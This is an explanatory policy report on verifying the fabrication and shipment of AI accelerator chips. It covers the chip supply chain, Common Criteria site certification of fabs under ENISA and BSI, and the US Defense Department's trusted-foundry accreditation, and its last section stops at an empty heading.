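# Verifying AI accelerator fabrication and shipment through site inspection and certification

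## How an AI accelerator is made, shipped and checked

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly the multiplication of large matrices. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the leading American accelerators, but contract manufacturers make the chips. The chips then pass through several more companies, often in several countries, before they are used in a data centre.

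Verifying fabrication and shipment means giving someone outside the supply chain good grounds to believe what the people inside it declare about which design the chips follow, how many there are, and whether they arrived untouched at a certain place. The verifier is the party that wants this assurance, and may be a customer, a regulator, a rival state or an international body. The inspected party is the company or state whose plants, chips or shipments the verifier checks. Buyers of chips for bank cards and weapons have wanted some of this assurance for decades. Governments are now interested because a large AI project needs many accelerators, which are physical objects that can be counted. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states policing an AI agreement would do better to track chips than to search for secret data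 centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

### From design file to data centre

The industry has no agreed map of this route, as Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledged at a 2024 meeting held by the US standards agency NIST (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*). He offered his own model with seven stages: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment. These stages follow the engineering work, but a verifier cares more about who holds the hardware at each point.

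An AI accelerator starts with its designer, whose engineers use purchased software tools and circuit blocks licensed from other firms to produce a layout file that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. Anyone who can edit that file, or a licensed block inside it, can plant a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit. A verifier can't find a Trojan planted this early by comparing the finished chip with its layout file, because the two will match.

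The file then goes to a fab, a plant that prints circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, owns the fabs that make most leading accelerators. A mask shop turns the file into masks, the patterned plates that the fab uses to print the chip layer by layer. An altered mask changes every chip printed from it, and even with a correct mask, someone could run extra wafers without recording them. Fabs guard against both with configuration control, a set of rules and records ensuring that only approved versions of designs, masks, recipes and firmware go into production and that every change is traceable.

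Printing takes many weeks and hundreds of steps, each with a recipe that somebody could adjust without changing a mask. The finished wafer is cut into dies, each the silicon for one chip before packaging. One 12-inch wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind the research group's data on chip components. Because some dies always fail, a plant could hide good ones by recording them as scrap, and nobody would look for them.

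Another company makes the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* that Samsung makes the base dies for its newest HBM on its own 4-nanometre process (the figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer). A verifier who examines only the processor therefore misses the logic circuitry in the base dies, which are in the same package but may come from a different company's fab.

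Packaging joins the processor die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). TSMC does most of this work itself, so the dies stay with one company. Outsourced assembly and test companies, or OSATs, package dies for others. Wang (2026), in *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*, reported in June that TSMC had signed a ten-year agreement with one of them, Amkor, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona. When the fab and the packager are different companies, someone has to move and count loose dies. A dishonest packager could swap a die, or keep some and report them as broken. It will always have some real breakage to report, because a failed packaging attempt can ruin both the die and the memory attached to it.

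Test houses then sort the chips by speed, disable faulty sections and write identities, settings and keys into them. The same silicon can leave this step as a faster or a slower product, which matters if only the slower one can legally be exported. An insider could change the settings, copy the keys or sell rejected chips. Ordinary production tests are designed to check whether a chip does what it should, and are much worse at detecting anything else it does.

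Finished accelerators go to firms that mount them on boards and build the boards into servers, then through distributors and freight companies to the buyer. Someone could load altered firmware or add a component at any of these stops. Diversion is easier than tampering, because a boxed server is ready to use and its legal owner may be the one diverting it. One defence is a tamper-evident seal, which does not prevent opening but leaves a detectable trace of it. Another is chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, where and when. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a chip that goes astray.

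Epoch AI assumes that after Nvidia takes over its dies from TSMC, testing and cutting the wafers takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. In its accounts for January 2026, Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of goods in process and another $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at cost and across all its businesses. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that the company had roughly 700,000 of its H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. A large gap between chips made and chips sold can therefore be innocent, and a verifier who compares only those two numbers will either raise false alarms or learn to expect the gap and miss a theft within it.

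### A narrow supply chain

Few companies hold these positions. TSMC took 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue across old and new processes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026). Its share is higher at the leading edge. Epoch AI estimates it at about 90%, and Epoch's model allows a range of 85% to 95% for processes of 5 nanometres and below.

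HBM has three major makers. According to Counterpoint figures in 박's report, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares shifted while the main makers stayed the same. China's CXMT is not on that list, though The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives it 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM.

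The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators that it forecasts for 2027, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. But packaging is spreading to other companies. Some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips should move to an Intel packaging method in the first half of 2027. Analysts in 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect ASE, Amkor and others to reach the equivalent of 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2028, compared with 260,000 at TSMC. An inspection scheme designed around a single packager would therefore need to be redesigned fairly soon.

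These shares are separate from buyers' shares of the output. The four big American designers together consumed over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, by one Epoch AI estimate, but only about 12% of leading-edge processor wafers. (A separate Epoch AI post puts their recent share of CoWoS at 80–85%.) CoWoS lines and HBM plants have worked almost entirely for AI, so a verifier who counts their output comes close to counting accelerators, although server processors will make that count less accurate as they take up more advanced packaging in 2027. Leading-edge fabs make many other chips. Smartphone chips still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), and the company's Arizona plant makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple. A wafer count alone at such a fab is a poor guide to the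 number of accelerators, and inspectors on the floor could see the business of customers unrelated to the inquiry.

### Integrity and accounting

Integrity means that a chip is what its maker declared. Accounting means that the maker declared every chip and that each one went where the maker said it would. Verifying one does not verify the other, because a smuggled accelerator usually has nothing wrong with it, and every chip in a batch could carry the same Trojan even if all the serial numbers are in order.

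Scher and Thiergart discuss two ways of keeping track of AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, which works only if nobody has smuggled chips away before the count. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location, but then the verifier must also know that each chip left the factory with the right reporting mechanism and enough protection against tampering.

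Evidence of integrity comes from the chip and from its design files, masks, recipes, firmware and circuit images. Evidence for accounting comes from totals, which no single chip can show. Suppose a packager reports 100,000 accelerators, each with eight stacks of HBM. It should have used 800,000 stacks, plus any it broke. If the memory makers' records show that they delivered 880,000, the missing 80,000 stacks are enough for another 10,000 accelerators. Breakage or unused stock might explain the difference, so the verifier has to inspect the broken stacks.

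Public data are too coarse for this. Epoch AI has to estimate chip numbers partly from company revenue, and wafer numbers from revenue and assumed prices. It estimates that TSMC produced 400,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimates about 385,000. These figures are close by the standards of market research, but at dozens of dies per wafer, the 15,000-wafer difference could amount to several hundred thousand accelerator dies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry in which chipmakers and fabs would enter production volumes, specifications and sales. This would give a verifier much finer data, but because the inspected parties would supply it, somebody would need to compare it with records they did not write.

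Some people in the industry hope to answer both questions with cryptography. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), an article from the chip industry's trade association, reports a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, who wants every major manufacturing step to leave a secure record. Digital signatures or similar methods would bind design files and manufacturing data to the finished silicon, and outside auditors would review the result. The article credits the cryptography with preventing both counterfeits and Trojans, which is plausible for counterfeits but seems to claim too much for Trojans. A signature can prove that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, but checking that the masks followed the file requires physical inspection. According to Rekhi and colleagues, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida said at the NIST workshop that whatever security designers build in early, they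 still need verification at the physical layout and again after fabrication.

A verifier can look for either kind of evidence at the plant or in the product. Site verification means auditing the plant and its procedures, including its gates, its records and its handling of masks and scrap. Site certification is a formal, time-limited finding, based on such an audit, that the plant meets a published security standard. Product verification means testing finished chips or taking them apart, and its coverage depends on how many chips the verifier can sample. Some proposals for AI agreements use both site and product verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on chips with built-in compliance functions, proposes sending inspectors to fabs at random to look for unregistered production, and selecting chips for tamper checks.

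### Who doubts whom

How useful a check is depends on who might be lying. A customer that doubts the plant can compare chips against the layout file if it designed the chip and so owns the file. The plant also has a commercial reason to let such a customer's auditors in. Checks that rely on the plant's own records, such as the scrap count or the log of wafers started, are weaker. A customer that only buys finished accelerators is worse off because it normally has no layout file to compare them with.

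A regulator who doubts the buyer has nearly the opposite problem. The designer and the fab may be honest and within reach of the law, so their records are useful evidence. Testing the chips achieves little, because the chips are genuine and the lie is about who will use them. Factory inspection can establish only how many chips left and to whom the seller addressed them. After that, the regulator depends on the buyer's paperwork and on visits that the buyer or the buyer's government can refuse. A false customer can also deceive an honest fab at the start of the supply chain, by ordering dies from it.

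Several checks are weaker when one state distrusts another that controls the designer, the plant and the buyer. Scher and Thiergart have this kind of opponent in mind, a well-resourced state trying to get round the agreement. Because that state controls both the layout file and the chip, a match between them shows only that they are consistent. Comparing the packager's books with the memory maker's is less useful if one government can dictate both, and making the latest holder answer for a missing chip does nothing if the holder diverted it on orders. The verifier can still use its inspectors' own observations, chips they select, and foreign suppliers' sales records. Those records cover less as a country builds its own industry, and China already has CXMT in memory and SMIC, the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, with about 5% of the industry's revenue on the figures in Lahiri's report.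 This makes the verifier more dependent on access to the plants, which a rival state has strong commercial and military reasons to restrict.

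## Site certification of smart-card chip plants under the Common Criteria

Some chip plants already admit outside auditors, because companies that sell chips for bank cards, passports and identity cards need proof that nobody can steal or alter a design during manufacture. These audits are part of certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of computer products. To get a certificate, a company states what its product protects and against what kind of attacker. A licensed laboratory tests these claims, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. TSMC describes certification as a key factor in whether a security chip can go on sale.

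Laboratory tests alone are not enough to secure a smart card, because an attacker who has the layout file, or a few stolen samples to practise on, has a much better chance of extracting its secret keys. The Common Criteria therefore include a class of requirements called ALC, for life cycle, on how and where companies design and make the product. In these rules, "the developer" means anyone who does this work, including mask shops, fabs, test houses and packagers as well as the chip's designer.

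In a requirement's code, such as ALC_CMC.5, CMC is the family (configuration management capabilities) and 5 is the level within it, with higher levels being stricter. The standard bundles requirements from all its classes into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. TSMC advertises its certified fabs as "EAL6", but a fab's certificate covers only the life-cycle requirements of EAL6 and doesn't mean that anyone has tested a chip from that fab to EAL6.

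### The life-cycle requirements

The standard calls configuration control "configuration management". The ALC_CMS family sets which items the developer must control, and ALC_CMC sets how tightly. At the top level of ALC_CMC, every item has a unique identifier, automated tools allow only authorised changes, and a log shows who made each change and when. The person who developed an item can't also accept it into the configuration management system. The controlled items include the design data, the product's parts, the records of known security flaws and the development tools.

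ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), version 1.1 of the EU cybersecurity agency's rules for these audits, extends the principle to manufacturing. The plant's system must ensure that it runs only the planned processes and recipes, in the right order, and documents every step. The auditor examines the configuration plan, the list of items and the change records. The auditor could test these by picking a lot (a batch, usually of 25 wafers) and asking which mask versions and recipes were used and who approved them. A plant that can't answer from its records fails the test. But the audit compares production with the approved version, so it can't reveal a Trojan that was already in the designer's file.

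Development security (ALC_DVS) covers the physical, procedural and personnel measures that keep the design secret and unaltered. The plant documents these measures and, at the higher of the two levels, must also explain why they are enough. The auditor examines the documents, then visits the plant to check whether staff follow the measures.

The delivery requirement, ALC_DEL, covers shipment to the customer. The developer must document and follow procedures that keep the product secure in transit. The auditor compares these procedures with shipping records and with what happens at the dispatch area. Transport between plants counts as development security instead, which affects what a certificate includes. *Rapport de certification* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, covers a Singapore site where UTAC adds solder bumps to wafers. It leaves out ALC_DEL because the site ships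 only to developers, not to end customers. Both requirements concern whether the product arrives intact, and neither covers whether the customer keeps it.

Life-cycle definition, ALC_LCD, is mostly paperwork. The developer describes the stages the product goes through and how it controls them. For a smart-card chip, ENISA lists design, mask production, wafer production, wafer test, assembly, card manufacture and personalisation (loading the holder's data), plus the shipments. The auditor compares this description with the sites and records. The comparison matters because the evaluator uses the description to decide which sites to visit. If a company sends its wafers to a subcontractor for thinning and omits that step from the description, nobody will visit the subcontractor.

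### From the fence to the truck

Under the Common Criteria, the evaluator decides what counts as adequate security at a site, so two laboratories could demand quite different things. European certification bodies therefore agreed on minimum requirements. Six national agencies published the current edition, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), with help from smart-card vendors and evaluation laboratories. ENISA based its version 1.1 on the previous edition. Under both texts, a plant must meet every objective that applies to it, but it can replace or omit a listed measure if it convinces the evaluator that the result is as secure. Many of the physical details, such as the thickness of window bars, are only examples.

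The laboratory starts with the plant's security documentation and turns the requirements into a checklist for the visit. At the perimeter, it looks for a detection layer that raises the alarm, such as a fence with vibration sensors, and a stop layer that delays the intruder, such as a brick wall or a reinforced door. ENISA wants evidence that the stop layer will hold for longer than the guards take to arrive. If the building has other users, the layers must also separate them from the secure work.

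People in the plant get access only to the areas their jobs require. Those responsible for an area approve each request, and the staff who set access rights should not also issue badges, so that no single employee can give someone unauthorized access. The system logs every attempt to enter. High-security areas should also require a second proof of identity, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. The plant must cancel access without delay when an employee leaves. An auditor can compare the list of working badges with the approvals and personnel records to find any that were never approved or should have been cancelled.

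The site's security rules also apply to auditors. ENISA classes laboratories and certification bodies, like customers, as third-party users, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders can't work in secure areas unsupervised, or take photographs or make recordings without permission. Visitors should be escorted at all times, along routes that keep restricted areas out of sight. These rules protect the designs of the plant's other customers, and a fab that makes chips for rival firms could hardly admit auditors without them. They also let the plant choose the auditor's route. A smart-card laboratory can ask for a detour and refuse to pass the plant if it doesn't get one. An inspector from a rival state would have to negotiate that right beforehand.

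The plant guards each item according to its classification. ENISA's scale runs from public through restricted, sensitive and critical to a special grade for very critical hardware designs. For the top two grades, ENISA recommends a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present for all access and actions. This makes it harder for one bribed engineer to copy a layout file or borrow a mask. The auditor can check the logs for entries by one person that lack a matching entry by a second.

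Masks, their pattern data and the wafers the fab prints with them all count as assets with a named owner. When design data travel between sites, a checksum, hash or digital signature should reveal any alteration. A mask has no such protection, so the fab needs a record from the mask shop, which normally uses an inspection machine to compare each finished mask with the design data. ENISA also expects a plant to inspect parts from untrusted sources if an alteration could compromise the product. Changes to the processing equipment need management approval and an audit log.

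A plant that follows version 1.1 keeps an inventory, records each manufacturing step, logs transfers within the site and traces what it destroys. These records contain the entries for a single ledger of wafers and dies, though version 1.1 doesn't prescribe one. Suppose a fab starts a lot of 25 wafers with 60 accelerator dies on each, and breaks one wafer. The other 24 hold 1,440 dies, of which 1,000 pass the wafer test. If the fab ships the wafers whole, the packager receives the 440 rejects too and has to account for them. If the packager's destruction log lists only 400, then 40 dies are missing, and the fab's own records won't show it. An auditor at one site therefore needs figures from the sites before and after it in the supply chain.

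Scrap gets the same protection as good product because a rejected smart-card chip can still reveal its design. The plant must destroy unwanted wafers, dies and packaged chips so thoroughly that the remains reveal nothing, and it should be able to trace every piece. ENISA's example is a rolling mill that cuts each edge of every die three times, with a camera recording the process. The plant can shred old masks or etch off the pattern. At an accelerator fab, these measures would do much to close the loophole of recording good dies as failures, provided that someone checks what goes into the mill, since the camera footage doesn't show whether a die is good or bad.

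The last stop is the loading area. The plant should keep a list of approved drivers and trucks, with photographs and licence plates, and keep drivers out of the secure areas. Outer doors should stay secured while the inner ones are open. Camera footage has to be clear enough to show an unplanned loading. The sender gives the recipient the number of boxes and pieces, the seal numbers, the route and the driver's name, preferably in encrypted form, and the recipient must check the shipment without delay and confirm its condition. (How well the seals resist an expert is a separate question.)

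ENISA waives transport security for a chip that can protect itself, as long as the recipient can be certain where the shipment came from. This is sensible for smart cards, since a thief gains little if they can't extract the chip's secrets. The exemption would suit accelerators badly, because a stolen accelerator is valuable for its computing power and may work well for the thief.

### From audit report to certificate

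An evaluator can audit a plant as part of evaluating one product, or the plant can apply for its own certificate. *Site certification*, a page from Germany's federal information security office (BSI), gives reuse as the main purpose of a separate certificate. If five companies have security chips made at the same fab, their product evaluations can all use the same site audit.

The operator applies to BSI and supplies a site security target, a document that defines the site, its activities and its security claims. A licensed laboratory evaluates the site against this document, and BSI then issues a certificate with an expiry date. For example, BSI's *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025) records the certificate for UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. The certificate covers UMC's headquarters in Hsinchu and a fab in Tainan, which TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated.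 It lists the assurance components ALC_CMC.5, ALC_CMS.5, ALC_DVS.2, ALC_DEL.1, ALC_LCD.1 (life-cycle definition) and ALC_TAT.3 (development tools). All except ALC_LCD.1 are the highest level in their family.

UMC's certificate runs from 19 March 2025 to 10 May 2027, a little under 26 months. The previous one, in BSI's *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2022), ran from 22 November 2022 to 28 February 2025. By those dates, UMC had no valid certificate for 18 days in March 2025. There is no reason to suspect a problem at the fab during that time, but a treaty that relied on such certificates would need a rule for gaps.

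TSMC's certificates cover specific fabs rather than the whole company, so a buyer who knows only that "TSMC is certified" cannot tell whether an auditor has ever visited the fab that made its chips. On 14 March 2025 BSI issued two certificates, one for Fab 2/5 and Fab 14A, and the other for Fab 2/5, Fab 3, Fab 7, Fab 8 and four phases of Fab 12. Neither includes Fab 18, the large plant in Tainan where TSMC runs its 5- and 3-nanometre processes. TSMC obtained certification for that plant separately.

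BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024), a certificate that ran until 15 May 2026, covers only one life-cycle phase, integrated-circuit manufacturing, and only at that site. It does not cover the designer's offices or the packaging plant, and it contains no chip names or production figures.

To cover a whole product, the product's evaluator therefore has to combine evidence from several sites. BSI's list from early 2025 includes Amkor packaging plants in Taiwan, a Samsung production line in South Korea, a German site of the wafer-cutting specialist DISCO and a laboratory company that analyses chips. The evaluator matches such sites to the stages in the product's life-cycle description, checks that each audit is recent enough and covers the right activity, and visits any site that has no usable audit. The handovers between sites need the most care, because a task can go undone even when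 every certificate is valid if each site assumes that another is responsible for it. For example, a fab may assume that its customer supplies authentic design data, and a bumping plant may assume that somebody else has arranged the transport.

Evaluators record their findings in a Site Technical Audit Report, or STAR. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Site Technical Audit Report (STAR) Template* has room for non-conformities and for points that the next evaluator must check before reusing the results. Its pages are marked "commercial in confidence". For the Singapore bumping site, UTAC (2025) published a 38-page site security target that gives the site's address, service and applicable standards, but the auditor's detailed findings go only to laboratories and certification bodies. This protects trade secrets well, but everyone else has to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

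Chipmakers accept the effort of certification because customers want it. GlobalFoundries spent single-digit millions of euros over two years on security and IT upgrades in Dresden, according to Semiconductor Digest, and the Dutch chip company NXP did much to drive the certification. TSMC prepared some of its newer plants in advance and had them certified during their first phase of operation, so they could start producing security chips without a long delay. Certification costs little compared with the billions needed to build a big fab.

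### The EU scheme

The European Union's own Common Criteria certification scheme, EUCC, began to apply in February 2025 and replaces national schemes. It gives the minimum site requirements a stronger legal basis. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* explains that the label "final" marks a supporting document that the EU has adopted with the scheme's implementing act or an amendment to it. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* page (2024) lists version 1.1 as archived and a final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as applicable. ENISA also recommends that developers fill in a published checklist before an audit.

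TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* acknowledges that the EUCC regulation has no explicit provision for site certificates. For more than a decade, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish certification bodies accepted each other's site audit reports under a working agreement that was never an official part of the scheme. Some customers of TrustCB, a certification body that sells site certification, feared that this mutual acceptance would end. TrustCB says its talks with the other bodies have been positive and that the agreement will continue. On 28 November 2025 it announced its own site certification scheme. TrustCB's *Site Certification* says the scheme is open to fabs, design centres, test facilities and even data centres if they play a part in making a product intended for a security evaluation.

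EUCC does provide for the audit report. ENISA's *STAR Methodology* (2025) recommends a common template so that laboratories and certification bodies can reuse findings for similar products, including those of other developers. This may preserve most of what manufacturers want. Reuse is less certain outside Europe. BSI notes that the international recognition arrangements don't automatically cover site certificates, and that each certification body decides case by case whether to use one, although TSMC presents its certificates as international recognition of its security. A state that wanted to rely on another state's audits of chip plants would have no existing treaty obligation to invoke.

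Many chip companies also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, which provides a different kind of assurance from Common Criteria site certification. The auditor checks that the organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews how they work, within a scope that the organisation has defined. The certificate covers this management system, not the products. It is relevant to problems such as computer viruses. TSMC's *Information Security* describes how the company scans tools for viruses before installing them in a fab. But an ISO 27001 auditor does not have to follow wafers from the mask through to the shredding of scrap. The Joint Interpretation Library organises its requirements along the lines of ISO 27001 and still calls that certificate "neither necessary nor sufficient" for passing a Common Criteria evaluation.

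### When the plant is the suspect

These controls assume that the plant's management wants to keep the product safe. The staff rules aim to reduce theft, fraud and misuse by employees, contractors and other users, and the walls keep out strangers. ENISA's text makes top management responsible for security. Management approves changes, appoints the security manager and controls the people who write the logs. A two-person rule works badly if both people take orders from a manager who wants to break it.

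A fab's owner could make extra accelerators in secret by running the lots at night under an engineering-test code, using the genuine masks and approved recipes, and sending the wafers out through a gate that the auditors did not ask about. The file for the declared product would stay in order because the secret lots would not be in it. An auditor might notice excess purchases of blank wafers or excess hours on the lithography machines, but would have to look at the whole plant's output to do so. Under the certification scheme, however, evaluators are supposed to interpret the requirements from the point of view of the product under evaluation.

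More than two years passed between UMC's certificates, so a plant could follow the rules during audits and break them in between. Internal audits cover part of that gap, and ENISA forbids internal auditors to audit their own work, but they are still employed by the company under suspicion. The plant also knows when the laboratory will visit, because it has to prepare documents and escorts.

The applicant normally chooses the laboratory and pays for the evaluation, so a laboratory that fails too many plants may lose work to a more lenient competitor. A commercial certification body faces a milder form of the same pressure.

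A defender of the scheme could reasonably answer that the laboratory doesn't issue the certificate. A certification body checks the laboratory's work and can withdraw its licence, which would cost the laboratory far more than losing one client. Other certification bodies can refuse to reuse a weak audit. Customers also check their suppliers' security themselves. In 2023, TSMC answered security questionnaires from 21 customers and went through security reviews by six. If someone cloned a bank card because a fab had been careless with its masks, the card's maker would want to know which laboratory had approved the fab. The defender could add that the scheme was not designed to find secret production, and that smart-card companies can use contracts and the courts to deal with a supplier who cheats.

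Site certification mostly works for customers, because the plant loses business if they stop trusting it. It works much less well between rival states. A government that wanted hidden accelerators could direct the plant, the local laboratory and the national certification body, and no customer could punish them. Using a foreign laboratory would help with the conflict of interest, but the plant would still control access by choosing the escort and holding the records. The scheme's checklists would still be useful to a treaty inspector, because they identify where a fab keeps evidence of what it made and come from an industry that has found it can tolerate outsiders examining that evidence.

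### Accelerators and certified fabs

Some of the plants that matter for AI already have site certification. By February 2024, TSMC counted ten fabs certified by BSI, including Fab 18A and Fab 18B, which run the processes that recent accelerators use, and an advanced packaging plant, Advanced Backend Fab 6A. Site certification doesn't make the accelerators certified products. In its public accounts of certification, TSMC mentions security chips for passports, identity cards, smart cards and electronic payments, but no AI accelerators. This is only weak evidence that no accelerator has been evaluated against the life-cycle requirements, because the chip designer, not TSMC, would apply for the product certificate.

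An ordinary accelerator wafer in Fab 18 does not necessarily get the same treatment as a passport chip, because a fab can reserve its strictest handling for the customers who need it. For the same assurance, an accelerator designer would have to write the product's security target, map every site from the design office to final delivery, and have an evaluator confirm that the certified procedures applied to its wafers. The designer could reuse the audits of the fab and the packager, but the memory makers' plants and the firms that assemble boards and servers might need new ones.

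Which sites were audited would depend on what the evaluator treated as the product. For devices in a protective casing, such as payment terminals, evaluators following the Joint Interpretation Library visit the developer, the final assembly site where someone verifies the incoming security-relevant parts, and the site where staff load the first keys. They do not have to visit every plant that makes components, including chips. If an evaluator treated a finished AI server the same way, the server could pass without anyone visiting the fab that made its accelerators.

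## The US Defense Department's accredited chip suppliers

For its most sensitive systems, the US Department of Defense buys custom chips from plants whose staff and owners the US government has vetted. The programme is based on the same idea as smart-card site certification, that a well-controlled plant makes trustworthy chips. Because the buyer is a government, it can also investigate the plant's employees, block a sale of the company and prosecute anyone who leaks a design.

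### From one fab to 83 suppliers

In the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, got chips from its own Special Processing Laboratory, which the American chipmaker National Semiconductor ran (Blessing, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, 2025). By the early 2000s a leading-edge fab cost billions of dollars and much of the industry was moving to Asia. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications.

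The department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program the following year ("foundry" is the industry's word for a fab that makes chips for other companies). It began with a contract with IBM, then the only US-based company that could supply the leading-edge chips they needed. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, that the strategy addressed the risks that someone would put malicious content into a chip or get critical information out. It did not address the risk of depending on a single company.

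In 2006 the department began adding suppliers of older types of chip. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a defence agency in California, finalised the criteria and accredited companies that met them. By August 2014 there were 63 accredited suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips. Chen and Shen, in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, reported a total of 83 in September 2024.

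The programme was smaller in practice than the list suggests. Industry officials told the GAO that customers made little use of the suppliers other than IBM, mainly because those suppliers lacked IBM's technology. According to Blessing, accreditation let a company bid for government contracts as a trusted supplier but didn't guarantee that it would win any.

### What DMEA accredits

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* covers companies that design chips, make masks, fabricate wafers, process them further, package and test chips, or act as brokers. An accredited supplier must maintain chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect the chips from reverse engineering and face no reasonable threat of a disruption in supply. Smart-card site certification has no equivalent of the supply requirement, which the program includes because the department may need the same chip for decades.

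Each accreditation covers particular activities at a particular site. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2016), dated January of that year, lists a former IBM plant in Vermont for mask making, fabrication, further processing and brokering, and another in Hopewell Junction, New York, only for fabrication and further processing. A customer who used the New York plant and wanted an accredited supplier at every step therefore had to get masks from an accredited site such as the Vermont plant, and have another company, such as Harris in Florida, package and test the chips. If any step went to a company outside the list, nobody had vetted the people who handled the chips there.

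Vetting people is central to the scheme. According to Mak, suppliers had to obtain security clearances for their facilities and personnel. The government normally clears only US citizens, after investigating their backgrounds. Facility clearance also involves checking the company's owners. A foreign-owned or foreign-controlled company can hold a clearance only if it accepts measures that keep the foreign owner away from classified work.

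An accredited fab can also serve commercial customers. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) describes the service at GlobalFoundries, the contract manufacturer that later took over IBM's fabs, as an overlay on its commercial production. According to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*, the company offers several levels of protection. The basic level is its own security package, the next adds handling under export-control rules, and the highest is "Trusted Category 1A". Segregation therefore depends largely on restricting who may handle a batch of wafers and see its data, and ordinary commercial wafers can go through the same building.

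DMEA reviews each accreditation every year under the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), about twice as often as UMC had to renew its Common Criteria certificate. DMEA also works for the buyer rather than the plant. But the listed duties cover protecting the customer's chips and don't require a fab to account for everything it makes.

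### The sale of IBM's fabs

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip fabrication business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates. The deal would give the department's only source of leading-edge trusted chips a foreign owner. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that can stop such deals on security grounds, approved the sale, and it closed in July 2015.

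The department moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm, with options to renew it each year until 2023. It had little choice. Mak told Congress that there was no near-term alternative to IBM's fabs. Ten years earlier, the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had urged it to plan for its future supply. The government could have blocked the sale, but that would have left the fabs with an owner that no longer wanted them.

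GlobalFoundries then did more damage in 2018 with a commercial decision to stop work on its 7-nanometre process and offer nothing more advanced than 12 nanometres. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*, two other chipmakers had made military and aerospace chips for years and insisted that their fabs were secure, but were outside the programme.

Accounts differ on how far behind the department was. Semiconductor Engineering put the limit of the department's secure access in the United States at 14 nanometres. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 90 nanometres as the most advanced process the programme supported in about 2018. The two figures may measure different things, since a fab can offer secure handling before it has full accreditation. GlobalFoundries'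 most advanced American plant, in Malta, New York, became a Category 1A supplier only in May 2023 (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

In September 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion, for chips at 12 nanometres and larger. The contract covers chips and access to the company's design resources as well as security, so its value is a poor guide to the cost of accreditation itself. GlobalFoundries agreed in 2019 to sell its Hopewell Junction fab to ON Semiconductor. The buyer, now called onsemi, announced DMEA accreditation for the site in October 2024 (onsemi, 2024).

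### The turn to "zero trust"

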